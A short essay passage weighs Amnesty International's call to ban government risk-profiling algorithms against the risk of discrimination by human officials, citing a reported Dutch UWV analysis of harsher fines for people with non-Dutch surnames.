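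Amnesty International wants to ban governments from using risk-profiling algorithms altogether, and to make them stop even before a ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). This puts people's interest in not being profiled above any gain in efficiency or accuracy. The position is coherent, but it would leave the decisions to officials, who can also discriminate. An internal analysis at the Dutch benefits agency UWV found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*). The agency's board had had the analysis for about ten months when journalists revealed it. Even under a ban on profiling, someone would need data about people's origins to check officials' decisions for discrimination.
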